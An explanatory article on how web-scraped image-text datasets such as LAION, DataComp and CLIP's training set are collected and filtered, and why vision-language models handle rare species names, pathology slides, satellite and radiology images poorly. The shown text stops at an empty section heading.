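# Image-text datasets collected from the web, and the rare and expert subjects they leave out

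## How does a model learn to name images from web captions?

An image-text dataset is a collection of images paired with text, usually from the web pages where the images appeared. The text is often alt-text, which a page supplies in case a browser cannot show the image or a reader cannot see it. The largest public datasets hold billions of image-text pairs, and most of them come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers use these datasets to train vision-language models, which connect images with words. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

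CLIP and its successors recognise everyday things well but many rare things badly. ImageNet, the usual benchmark, tests how well a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, mostly common objects and animals. CLIP models classify 60 to 80% of the photographs correctly, but *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports more than ten classes, including the night snake, on which their accuracy is below 10%. These failures start with how the models learn.

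### Web text in place of hand labels

Before CLIP, most image classifiers learned from pictures that people had labelled one by one, such as the 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set. A classifier trained this way has one output for each class on a fixed list and cannot give any other answer. To add a class, someone has to gather and label more pictures, and for a species of leafhopper this takes an entomologist. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *CLIP*, that such datasets take a lot of labour and money to build and teach only a narrow set of concepts.

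The web already has enormous numbers of captions, and their vocabulary isn't limited to a fixed list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trace the idea of learning from captions back to Mori and colleagues in 1999. In 2016 Joulin and colleagues modernised the approach by training networks to predict the words in the titles, descriptions and hashtags of Flickr photos. A year later Li and colleagues extended the method to phrases and reached 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet without using its labels. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, reached 76.2%.

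Researchers call learning from web captions weak supervision because the captions are a noisy and incomplete training signal. Nobody wrote them to teach a model, so the model needs a large number of them. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP-style training with a closely matched method that uses only images. With too little data, training with captions gave worse results than training on images alone. Captions began to help at roughly 50,000 images for COCO, whose captions were written by paid annotators following instructions, at 200,000 for a filtered set of alt-text, and at 500,000 for raw Flickr titles.

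### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. In a standard mid-sized version, the image encoder has 86 million parameters and cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into small squares. The text encoder has 63 million parameters and reads at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Both encoders output vectors of 512 numbers, so pictures and sentences become points in the same space.

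Cosine similarity measures how closely two such vectors match in direction. To compute it, the model scales each vector to length 1, multiplies the two number by number and adds up the products. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Training adjusts both encoders so that matching images and texts end up with similar vectors. It proceeds in batches. Take a batch of $B$ pairs, write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, and let $\alpha$ be a positive scale factor. The contrastive loss, which training makes as small as it can, is

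$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\alpha s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$ when it chooses among all the captions in the batch. The second runs the other way, from a caption to the images. A right match with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the sum, and one with probability 0.05 adds about 3, so confident mistakes dominate. The model learns $\alpha$ along with everything else, up to a ceiling of 100 in the original CLIP. (A footnote by Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, a benchmark for comparing training sets, prints this loss without the logarithm and the minus sign. Minimising that version would push matching pairs apart, so it can only be a slip of notation.)

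The wrong answers in each batch come from whatever other pairs happen to be in it. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, describe this as a classification problem whose classes change at every step. They think this protects rare classes somewhat, because only a few of the dominant classes are present in any batch to compete with them. They reproduced the effect in an ordinary classifier by training it with a random subset of classes at each step.

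Random batches make the matching task easy. A photo of a night snake in a batch of sofas, weddings and car adverts only has to land nearer to "night snake" than to the other captions, so a vector that means roughly "snake" is enough. Training pushes the model to tell a night snake from a king snake only when the batch contains both. If one pair in a million shows a king snake, about one in a thousand random batches of 1,024 pairs will contain one.

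The training method has changed less than one might expect since 2021. *TIPSv2* (2026) still trains its encoder with the CLIP loss and adds two losses that need no text. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that the usual text encoder was too small and its 77-token window too short, and replaces the encoder with a language model.

### Naming a picture without training examples

Zero-shot classification reuses the training task as a test, with class names where the captions used to be:

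1. Put each class name into a template such as "a photo of a {label}". The template helps because the texts in the training data are seldom a single word. Where a name is ambiguous, testers add context: "a type of pet" tells the encoder that "boxer" means the dog and not the athlete.
2. Run each sentence through the text encoder. Many testers use several templates per class and average the vectors.
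3. Run the picture through the image encoder and take its cosine similarity to each class vector.
4. Multiply the similarities by the scale factor, exponentiate, and divide each result by their sum. The class with the highest probability is the answer.

In this invented example, the scale factor is 100, the picture shows a mountain hare, and the three similarities are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The last two columns use the hare's Latin name, *Lepus timidus*, instead of its English one. The Latin name rarely appeared in the text encoder's training data, so the encoder encodes it poorly and the similarity drops to 0.22.

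| Class | Similarity, English name | Probability | Similarity, Latin name | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain hare / *Lepus timidus* | 0.30 | 0.993 | 0.22 | 0.047 |
| rabbit | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.947 |
| squirrel | 0.20 | 0.00005 | 0.20 | 0.006 |

In the first row, the hare's probability is $e^{30}/(e^{30}+e^{25}+e^{20}) \approx 0.993$. Without the scale factor, the same similarities would give it only 0.35, so scaling makes small differences in angle have a large effect on the probabilities. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the names provided, so the model has no output to indicate that it has not learned a word. It labels the hare a rabbit with 95% confidence, although the picture's vector has not changed.

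Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, tested an open version of CLIP on photographs of 200 bird species. It scored 6.92% with Latin names in the prompt and 76.27% with common English names on the same photographs. Adding written descriptions of the birds to the Latin names raised the score only to 10.44%.

Their explanation is that the training texts seldom contain the Latin names. In a broader test of 810 species, they found only 468 of the scientific names anywhere in LAION-400M, the model's 400 million training pairs. Missing names can't fully explain the result for the birds, since 190 of those 200 Latin names occur there at least once. How often a name occurs presumably matters more than whether it occurs. A common name such as "black stork" also describes the animal, which may account for part of the gain. For flowers,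 Latin names scored higher than common ones, 77.28% to 73.49%, perhaps because gardeners and seed shops use Latin names.

### What a probe can tell that a name cannot

A linear probe tests the image encoder without the text encoder. The tester freezes the image encoder, computes vectors for labelled pictures, and trains a simple classifier that can only separate the vectors with flat boundaries. A few-shot test does the same, usually with 1 to 16 labelled pictures per class. If the probe does well, the image vectors hold the information needed to tell the classes apart.

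If a model has a low zero-shot score but a high probe score, the problem is probably in how it matches names to images. For example, images of hares may sit in their own region of the embedding space, while the text embedding for "hare" falls outside it. If both scores are low, the image encoder has probably failed to keep the distinction, though a probe can also fail because it has too few labels.

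A zero-shot classifier normally scores somewhat below a probe, because only the probe has seen labelled examples. On most datasets, Radford and colleagues found CLIP's zero-shot accuracy 10 to 25 points below that of a probe trained on the full labelled set. Only a much larger gap, such as the one between 6.92% and the accuracy evidently possible on those bird photographs, is informative about a particular subject.

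Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, put a price on a class name in labelled pictures. Let $\sigma^2$ measure how widely the pictures of a class scatter around their centre, and $\tau^2$ how far the name's vector tends to lie from that centre. With $n$ labelled pictures whose average vector is $\bar{x}$, and a name with vector $t$, the best estimate of the centre is

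$$\hat{m} = \frac{n\,\bar{x} + \kappa\, t}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The name counts for exactly as much as $\kappa$ pictures. The measured $\kappa$ for CLIP is about 4. This fits CLIP's accuracy on a standard suite of 11 datasets, which is 65.1% zero-shot, compared with 58.0% for a probe trained on two labelled pictures per class and 68.0% for one trained on four. The value is about 8 for Perception Encoder, a much stronger recent model, and 1 for a text encoder trained on only 12 million captions.

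These are averages, and the formula assumes the same $\tau^2$ for every class, an assumption that looks weakest for rare subjects. If a word rarely appeared in the text encoder's training data, $\tau^2$ is large, $\kappa$ is close to zero, and two or three labelled photographs would help more than the name.

Scores on the two tests can also diverge for reasons unrelated to the pictures. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained 30 combinations of image and text encoder on each of two datasets. For most image encoders, enlarging the text encoder past some size lowered the zero-shot average, with the largest drops on fine-grained tasks, while probe scores rose or levelled off. They attribute the drop to overfitting by the oversized text encoder.

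### ImageNet and the average score

Most papers in this field report ImageNet accuracy first and then an average over many test sets. Radford and colleagues averaged over 27 or 36 datasets depending on the test, Char and colleagues used 40, and Gadre and colleagues scored every training set on 38, ranging from everyday photographs to satellite images and slides of metastatic tissue.

Ranking training sets by ImageNet accuracy is defensible. Gadre and colleagues, who held the model fixed and varied the data, whereas Char and colleagues varied the model, found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the average across their test suite. Zero-shot and probe rankings also agreed almost perfectly. On individual test sets, though, the correlation with ImageNet varied widely and was sometimes negative.

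An average score can also hide poor results on particular subjects. If a model loses 20 points on one of 38 tests, its mean score falls by only about half a point. Individual classes within ImageNet affect the average even less. Raising accuracy on ten of them from 10% to 80% would add 0.7 points to the overall score. A developer who optimizes for that score therefore has little reason to improve accuracy on a single class such as the night snake.

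### Three ways to leave a subject out

"The dataset doesn't cover it" can mean quite different things.

Images taken with a microscope or satellite may rarely appear on ordinary web pages, and may therefore be missing from the dataset. In that case, neither encoder has examples to learn from, so zero-shot scores will be poor, and a probe will do only as well as features learned from other pictures allow.

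A dataset may include images of a subject but not the name used to test the model. This is the Latin bird problem, and it is the easiest of the three to fix because the tester can use a different name. Parashar and colleagues (2024) did this for everyday classes too, replacing "cash machine", for example, with "ATM", which appears ten times as often in LAION's captions. Replacing each class name with its most common synonym worked better than using prompts that people had tuned by hand.

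Even when a dataset contains both the images and the names, its captions may never mention the distinction that matters. People seldom describe what is already visible in a photograph they post. Santurkar and colleagues separate descriptive captions, which could stand in for the picture, from complementary ones, which add context such as where it was taken. Flickr titles are mostly complementary, and one COCO image-caption pair was about as useful for training as five Flickr pairs.

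Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Two Effects, One Trigger* how captions shape the image encoder. They trained five models on pictures of digits that also varied in colour, thickness, size and other attributes. Each model's captions always named one factor, different for each model, and mentioned the others only by chance. Each model organised its vectors around the factor its captions always named. The image encoder processes a picture without its caption, so it can best match the two by encoding the details that captions usually mention.

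Most of the models Schrodi and colleagues tested are biased towards objects, even though attribute words are more frequent than object words in LAION-2B's captions, so raw word counts do not explain the bias. It depends on how likely a caption is to mention a thing when the picture shows it. However, across 98 models, a weaker bias towards objects did not go with better recognition of attributes. Models that were good at objects tended to be good at attributes too, so differences in general quality may hide much of the bias's effect on attribute recognition.

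A probe can fail because the captions left out a distinction or because the dataset left out the images, and these causes are hard to tell apart from scores alone. An encoder trained on images without captions, such as DINOv3, offers a partial check. Bensaid and colleagues trained probes on the vectors of SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, first alone and then joined to DINOv3's. Adding DINOv3 helped most on aircraft models (12.3 points) and satellite images (4.7 points), where small visual details decide the class. This would be expected if captions had taught SigLIP to ignore those details. But the two models were trained on different sets of images, so some of the gain may come from DINOv3's training images.

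## How is a dataset of billions of image-text pairs collected?

Builders of open image-text datasets usually first gather a candidate pool, which is every pair they can download and are willing to keep, and then select the pairs that a model will train on. Gadre and colleagues documented both stages closely for their DataComp benchmark, so their candidate pool, CommonPool, is a good example to follow. The text in its pairs is alt-text, and much of it is poor.

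### Alt-text and its defects

A web page includes each picture through a line of code that gives the picture's address and sometimes a short text, called alt-text, such as `alt="mountain hare in the snow"`. Screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people, speak this text. Search engines also use it, as Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) note in *Who's in and who's out?*, an audit of DataComp's filtering. Many site owners therefore write alt-text to rank higher in search results, whether or not it describes the picture.

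WebAIM (2023), a web accessibility organisation, ran an automatic checker over the home pages of a million leading websites. Of the 43 million images there, 22.1% had no alt-text. Of those with alt-text, 10.9% had useless text, such as "image", "blank" or a file name, or text that only repeated the words beside the image. WebAIM puts the total at "over one third" of images, which looks slightly too high because the 10.9% applies only to images with alt-text. The total comes to about 31%.

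Alt-text has barely improved since. Two editions later, WebAIM (2025) found that fewer images lacked alt-text (18.5%) but more of the existing alt-texts were useless (13.4%), so about 29% of images had missing or useless alt-text. In the 2026 edition, according to Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*, 10.8% of alt-texts were useless and 53.1% of home pages still had at least one image without alt-text.

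For someone building a dataset, the loss is larger than these figures show. The checker accepts empty alt-text, which is the correct way to mark a decorative image, but an empty text gives a model nothing to learn from. Home pages may also be a poor guide to the rest of the web because they are full of banners and icons. An article about hares may well have better alt-text than the home page that links to it.

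Text that passes such a check can still contain very little information about the image. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the 1.8 billion pairs on which Google trained ALIGN, an early rival of CLIP, and prints a few of them chosen at random. "Motorcycle front wheel" is a usable description. "File frankfurt airport skyline 2017 05 jpg" is a file name that happens to contain a description, and "thumbnail for version as of 21" doesn't indicate what the picture shows.

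Photo-sharing sites also contain many images without useful text. OpenAI considered training CLIP on YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr photos, but many titles were automatic file names, and some descriptions only listed the camera's exposure settings. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, only 15 million photos had a title or description in natural English. OpenAI judged that too few and turned to the wider web.

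### CommonPool, from 88 billion addresses to 12.8 billion pairs

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month, along with metadata files that list what each page contained. Gadre and colleagues took all the files from 2014 to November 2022 and extracted the address of every image that had a non-empty alt-text. They removed repeated pairs of address and text, which left about 88 billion candidates. They had not yet examined the images, so a photograph stored at two addresses counted twice.

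They shuffled this list and tried to download about 40 billion of the images. They did not try the other 48 billion. About 16.8 billion of the downloads (42%) succeeded. Many of the addresses were years old, and presumably the pictures had moved or the sites had closed.

This step involved no judgement about quality, but it matters for rare subjects because only about 19% of the original addresses produced a picture. At that rate, ten million addresses for sofas would still yield about two million pictures, but 50 addresses for a rare subject would yield only about ten.

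The team then removed unsafe content. One classifier scored each text for toxicity, threats, sexual content and four other categories, and the team dropped the pair if any score exceeded 0.1. They filtered the images in the same way, using a second classifier trained on 682,000 labelled pictures. The two filters removed about 19% of the pairs and left 13.6 billion.

The team chose a strict threshold for images. In a random sample of 40,000, their classifier flagged 14.4%, while Google's commercial one flagged 3.5%, so it probably removed many harmless images. It also missed large numbers of images from sexually explicit websites, which Hong and colleagues found in the remaining data.

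The team then searched for copies of test images, because ImageNet pictures are common on the web and a model trained on a test photograph may score well by remembering it. A copy detector, which can recognise a photo after someone has recompressed or recoloured it, flagged about 2.8% of the downloads. In a separate trial, about 90% of the images it flagged were copies, but it found only roughly 80% of all true copies, so some test images surely remain. Removing the flagged images left 13.1 billion pairs. The team drew 12.8 billion of these at random, a figure that fits the benchmark's design of four nested pools, each ten times as large as the one below it.

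| Stage | Pairs left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct image addresses with alt-text | 88 billion | |
| Downloads attempted | 40 billion | 45% |
| Downloads that succeeded | 16.8 billion | 42% |
| After removal of unsafe content | 13.6 billion | 81% |
| After removal of copies of test images | 13.1 billion | 96% |
| Random draw: CommonPool | 12.8 billion | 98% |

The download software also shrank large images so that the longer side was at most 512 pixels. This does little harm if the model only takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, but a satellite scene or microscope slide may lose detail that an expert would look for. The software blurred faces to protect privacy, and in two trials the blurring lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 and 1.3 points.

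Gadre and colleagues released CommonPool as a list of web addresses and texts, without the images. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images again, and presumably gets fewer each year. The list includes a digital fingerprint of each image, so users can tell if the image at an address has changed.

None of these steps checked whether the text fits the picture. Dataset builders have handled that in several ways.

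### Selecting pairs from a list of search terms

For CLIP, OpenAI began with a list of 500,000 search terms and looked for image-text pairs whose text contained one of them. The list had four parts:

- every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia;
- two-word phrases whose words appear together much more often than chance would predict;
- the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume;
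- every entry in WordNet, a lexical database of English, that the other three had missed.

OpenAI kept at most 20,000 pairs per term so that popular subjects would not dominate the dataset. It collected 400 million pairs in total, which it has not released. Researchers at Meta later recreated the list of terms and the cap in a public method called MetaCLIP.

The cap limits how many pairs common subjects get, but it can't add pairs for rare ones. If every term had reached the cap of 20,000, the dataset would hold 10 billion pairs, but it holds 400 million, an average of 800 per term. If each pair counts towards a single term, at most 20,000 terms, or 4% of the list, can have reached the cap. The remaining terms, at least 96% of the list, have only as many pairs as the search found.

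ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, so every ImageNet class, including the night snake, was on OpenAI's list of search terms. The number of night snake pairs OpenAI found depended on how many people had posted an image of one with its name in the accompanying text.

This approach also limits the vocabulary. A species name that isn't in WordNet, is too rare in Wikipedia and has no popular article was never a search term. Pictures of that species could get into the dataset only if their text matched another term, such as "beetle".

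### Selecting pairs with simple rules

With Conceptual Captions (2018), Google tried to get clean captions from alt-text without paying anyone to write them. *Creating Conceptual Captions* describes a pipeline that started from billions of web pages. Filters for size, shape and adult content discarded more than 65% of the candidate images. Text filters then rejected captions containing search-engine keywords, hashtags or strongly emotional language, keeping only 3% of those they checked. Together, the two steps kept about 1% of candidates.

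In later steps, an image classifier labelled each picture, and Google kept the pair only if the text mentioned one of the labels. Software then replaced specific names with general ones, so a film star's name became "actor". Finally, Google dropped captions that mentioned any type of thing with 100 or fewer examples, leaving 3.3 million pairs.

The pipeline removed specific names first and then whatever was still rare. These choices are sensible for a captioning system, since nobody can tell an actor's name from an image without already knowing the face, but they are about the worst possible for rare subjects. In 2021 Google relaxed many of the rules and got about 12 million pairs, in a dataset called Conceptual 12M.

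ALIGN went the other way in the same year. Jia and colleagues collected alt-text as Conceptual Captions had, but skipped most of the cleaning. They kept an image if its shorter side was longer than 200 pixels, its longer side was less than three times the shorter, it wasn't pornographic, and it had no more than 1,000 different alt-texts attached to it. They also removed copies of test images. For the text, they discarded:

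- any alt-text shared by more than 10 images, such as "1920x1080" or "alt_img";
- any with fewer than 3 or more than 20 words;
- any that contained a rare token, meaning one outside the 100 million most frequent words and word pairs in the raw data.

ALIGN discarded an image and its whole caption if the caption contained a rare word. This rule is probably less strict than it sounds, because the list of 100 million accepted entries is far longer than any dictionary and most likely includes established Latin names. Jia and colleagues give a string of web-page parameters as their example of what the rule removes.

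The length rule may exclude more species photographs. If a photographer enters only a two-word name as the alt-text, such as "night snake" or *Lepus timidus*, the pair is too short to keep. DataComp's basic filter has the same limit and accepts only captions of more than two words and more than five characters. Losing these pairs matters less for a common animal, because plenty of its other photographs have full-sentence captions. For an animal with a few dozen pictures on the web, the name alone may be the usual caption.

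ALIGN reached 76.4% on ImageNet without training on its labels, against 76.2% for CLIP, which had less than a quarter as many pairs. Jia and colleagues conclude that scale can make up for noise. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the two models had different encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. ImageNet also covers mostly common things, and a dataset can lose many pairs that show them and still have enough.

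### Selecting pairs with a CLIP model

After OpenAI released the trained CLIP model, others could use it to judge image-text pairs, and it has become the standard filter. A pair's CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the model's vector for the image, $u$, and its vector for the text, $v$, which is $\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$. Dataset builders set a cut-off and discard every pair that scores below it.

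Suppose a web page has a photograph of a mountain hare with the alt-text "mountain hare in the snow". Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but four are enough to show the arithmetic:

1. The image encoder gives $u = (2, 3, 6, 0)$. Its length is $\sqrt{4 + 9 + 36 + 0} = 7$.
2. The text encoder gives $v = (4, 4, -1, 4)$. Its length is $\sqrt{16 + 16 + 1 + 16} = 7$.
3. The products add up to $8 + 12 - 6 + 0 = 14$.
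4. The score is $14 / (7 \times 7) \approx 0.286$.

Whether the hare is included depends on who is collecting. LAION, a non-profit that set out to imitate OpenAI's unreleased data, took pairs from Common Crawl and scored them with one of the smaller CLIP models, ViT-B/32. The minimum score was 0.3 for LAION-400M (2021), which excludes the hare, but 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B (2022), which is low enough to include it.

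Now suppose the page's author had written "*Lepus timidus* in winter coat" instead, and the text encoder, which was trained on few examples of the Latin name, gives $v = (3, 6, -2, 0)$. The length is again 7, the products add up to $6 + 18 - 12 + 0 = 12$, and the score is about 0.245. Both versions of LAION reject the pair, although the photograph is the same and the caption is more exact. The example is invented, but the filter always measures how well a text fits a picture according to the model that does the scoring, so gaps in that model affect which pairs are kept.

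Gadre and colleagues instead ranked all of CommonPool by CLIP score and kept the top 30%, so their cut-off is the score of the lowest-ranked pair they kept. That score is 0.281 with ViT-B/32, almost the same as LAION's 0.28, and 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14. Each model has its own vectors and its own spread of scores, so the lower cut-off doesn't mean a laxer filter. The Latin caption's 0.245 in the example came from the smaller model, so it shouldn't be compared with 0.243.

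They chose 30% by training models on subsets of different sizes and comparing their test scores. Random subsets always did worse than the full pool, and the smallest did much worse. Subsets chosen by CLIP score did best at an intermediate size. At the largest scale, with the same model and amount of computing, training on the whole pool gave 72.3% on ImageNet and training on the top 30% gave 76.4%. Hong and colleagues object that tuning the cut-off on a chosen set of tests builds the priorities behind those tests into the data, and they found that the filter excludes some groups of people more often than others.

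LAION's English part had a second rule, that the text had to be in English. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's recipe to CommonPool, it kept 1.3 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs. The score alone would have kept about 3.8 billion, so the language test removed roughly two thirds of the pairs that passed the score threshold. Models trained on 130 million pairs from each source, selected under the same rule, performed almost equally well on ImageNet, scoring 55.3% with CommonPool's pairs and 55.7% with LAION's.

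DataComp-1B, the best training set that Gadre and colleagues built, contains the pairs that ranked in the top 30% by the larger model's score and also passed a second filter based on the pictures alone. For the second filter, they sorted the image vectors of pairs with long enough English captions into 100,000 groups of similar pictures, and kept only the groups that were the nearest match for at least one ImageNet training photograph. Of CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs, 1.4 billion passed both filters, and a model trained on them reached 79.2% on ImageNet. Part of that gain was to be expected, because the second filter selected pictures that resembled ImageNet's. But the average over all 38 tests also rose, from 65.0% with the CLIP score alone to 66.3%.

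### The main datasets, 2018 to 2026

The builders of LAION-5B started from 50 billion image-text pairs. Hong and colleagues recount that LAION took the dataset down in December 2023 after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. LAION has since replaced it with a revised version.

The newest datasets vary widely in size. WebLI-100B, which Google researchers described in 2025, has 100 billion pairs. MONET, a dataset built for training image generators, has 103.8 million, about a thousandth as many (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, *MONET*, 2026).

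Aubin and colleagues pooled six existing datasets, with about 2.9 billion pairs in total, and did no new crawling. Most of the pairs came from LAION and from COYO, a Korean collection that also draws on Common Crawl. For those two, they required images of at least 512 by 512 pixels and a score of at least 5 from a model that predicts how attractive people will find an image. About 91 million of some 2.8 billion passed. They then removed unsafe images, near-duplicates, watermarked images and images from stock-photo sites. Four models wrote new captions for the remaining images, and this captioning took 79% of the project's 175,000 hours of GPU time. The team made about 13.8 million of the final images itself with three image generators.

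DataComp-1B was left out because it overlaps heavily with LAION and COYO. Most of the open datasets in the table are selected from Common Crawl, so a picture that isn't in that archive, or is there without any text, is missing from all of those datasets.

| Dataset | Year | Pairs | Source | Main rule for keeping a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | Web pages | Strict cleaning; specific names replaced; rare types dropped |
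| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | Web pages | The same approach with looser rules |
| CLIP's training set | 2021 | 400 million | Various public web sources | Text contains one of 500,000 terms; at most 20,000 pairs per term |
| ALIGN's training set | 2021 | 1.8 billion | Web pages | Limits on caption length, repeated captions and rare words |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 400 million | Common Crawl | CLIP score of at least 0.3 |
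| LAION-5B, English part | 2022 | 2.3 billion | Common Crawl | CLIP score of at least 0.28; English text |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | Common Crawl | Basic rules for image and text |
| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion | Common Crawl | Unsafe content and copies of test images removed; no quality filter |
| DataComp-1B | 2023 | 1.4 billion | CommonPool | Top 30% by CLIP score; picture resembles ImageNet's |
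| WebLI-100B | 2025 | 100 billion | Web pages | Harmful images and personal information removed |
| MONET | 2026 | 103.8 million | Mostly LAION and COYO | Large, attractive images without duplicates or watermarks; new captions |

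## What is missing from the web before any filtering?

A picture gets into a candidate pool only if a public web page displays it with alt-text, Common Crawl visits that page, and the picture is still at its address when someone tries to download it. Many expert images fail at least one of these conditions. Hospitals keep scans on private servers, space agencies distribute satellite data through their own archives, and journals put the expert description in the caption, not in the alt-text that dataset builders collect.

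### How many expert images does LAION contain?

The few direct counts come from LAION. *SkyScript* (2023), which introduces a dataset for remote sensing (images taken from satellites or aircraft), reports one of them. The team trained a simple classifier on the CLIP vectors of 2,000 remote-sensing images and 50,000 other images, and ran it over all 2.3 billion pairs in LAION's English part. It flagged 726,000 as remote sensing, about one in 3,200.

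The classifier was right on all but about two of its 5,200 test images (99.96%), but that isn't accurate enough for something as rare as satellite images. If both mistakes were ordinary pictures that it took for satellite images, the same error rate over 2.3 billion pairs would produce about 920,000 false positives, more than the 726,000 pairs it flagged in total. The true rate of such mistakes must be lower, but a large part of the flagged pairs could still be something else.

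Czerkawski and Francis (2023), in *From LAION-5B to LAION-EO*, searched by image similarity instead. They took 3,456 cloudless images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, and looked up the 100 most similar pictures in LAION-5B for each. After they removed duplicates, small or unreachable pictures and poor matches, 24,933 remained. Looking up 1,000 similar pictures for each image left 112,985. The total was still growing, so it is a lower bound.

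Pathology is rarer still. *A New Era in Computational Pathology* (2024), a survey, lists 32,041 pathology pairs in the OpenPath dataset that were extracted from LAION-5B, or about one in 180,000 of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pairs. *Quilt-1M* (2023) retrieved the 3,000 nearest LAION pairs for each of 1,000 pathology examples and had 22,682 left after removing duplicates and non-English text. The searches could have returned up to three million results, so their results must have overlapped heavily, which suggests that they found most of the pairs resembling the examples. But both datasets relied on a CLIP model to judge resemblance, so they would have missed any slide that the model grouped with other images, such as fabric patterns.

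All these counts were made after LAION had discarded pairs with low CLIP scores, so a low count can mean either that the web lacks the pictures or that the filter removed them. A count in CommonPool, which has no quality filter, would distinguish the two, but nobody appears to have published one. There also seems to be no count of radiology images or species photographs in either collection. The closest for species is Parashar and colleagues' search for Latin names in LAION-400M's captions, which did not examine the pictures.

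### Private scans and separate archives

Health privacy laws, such as HIPAA in the United States, generally forbid hospitals to publish identifiable scans without the patient's permission. Removing the identifying details makes sharing legal, but someone has to do that work and check it. *BIOMEDICA* (Lozano, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names privacy and the effort of expert labelling as obstacles to sharing medical images at scale.

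Crawlers can't reach some large collections. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, a review, reports that the pathology assistant PathChat uses an image encoder trained on patches from about 100,000 slide scans. Its developers also used 1.18 million image-caption pairs from published articles and in-house collections, and the full set isn't public.

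Some expert images are on the web, but in places that a general crawl covers poorly. Pathologists discuss cases on Twitter, and social networks show much of their content only to people who log in. The pathology dataset OpenPath contains 116,504 image-text pairs from Twitter posts and 59,869 from replies, together more than five times as many as it contains from LAION.

Most satellite images are free, but people get them from specialist archives, searching by place and date. *A comprehensive GeoAI review* (2024) lists a different NASA data centre for each of three sources: Landsat, an ozone instrument and a soil-moisture satellite. It adds that operators restrict access to some of the sharpest images, partly because they show sensitive sites.

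Requesting satellite images directly from an archive can yield far more of them than LAION holds. *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Foundation Models without Annotations via Ground Remote Alignment* (2023) describes a team that used the recorded locations of ordinary photographs to request satellite images of the same places through Google's Earth Engine. The team gathered 10.2 million pairs of ground and aerial images at a resolution of one metre per pixel and 8.7 million at ten metres. The satellite images came without text, so the team paired them with photographs.

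### Formats that a web crawl misses

Dataset builders find pictures by reading the image tags that Common Crawl has recorded for each page. They miss files offered for download and pictures that a viewer program draws on the screen, because neither has an image tag.

Radiology images usually lose information before they reach the web. Hospital scanners save them as DICOM files, which browsers don't display. A CT scan in this format is a stack of slices with thousands of grey levels, and radiologists adjust the brightness range to look at lung or bone. People who put a scan on a web page usually export one slice at one brightness setting, with 256 grey levels.

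Whole-slide scans in pathology are too big for a normal web page. They contain a billion pixels or more, so models have to process them in patches, as *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images* explains. If a crawler did find a scan of 40,000 by 25,000 pixels, CommonPool's software would shrink it to 512 by 320, and each remaining pixel would cover a square of about 78 by 78 original ones. At a common scanning resolution of 0.25 micrometres per pixel, that square is nearly 20 micrometres wide, larger than most cell nuclei, so a pathologist could no longer see the features that decide a diagnosis.

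Satellite pictures posted online have usually lost their infrared bands, which crop and water specialists depend on. Sentinel-2 records 13 bands of light, several of them infrared, while a web picture and CLIP's image encoder both have three colour channels. The raw values also run from 0 to 10,000 and are mostly near the bottom of that range, so an unprocessed image looks almost black. To make their images resemble web pictures so that CLIP could use them, Czerkawski and Francis divided each value by 10,000. If an image's average was then below 0.25, they multiplied the whole image by 0.5 over that average, up to a factor of 8. For example, an image with an average raw value of 800 has an average of 0.08 after the division, so it is multiplied by 6.25 and ends with an average of 0.5. Anyone who posts a satellite picture online has processed it in a similar way.

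Scientific articles hold many expert pictures, often inside PDFs, where figures have no image tag. *Creating clear and informative image-based figures for scientific publications* cites an analysis of 8 million images from more than 650,000 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The analysis classed 22.7% of the images, about 1.8 million, as photographs, a group that includes microscope and radiology images. Lozano and colleagues later extracted 24 million image-caption pairs of all kinds from the same archive. They read the captions from structured article files, so they didn't need alt-text.

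### Sites that block the crawler

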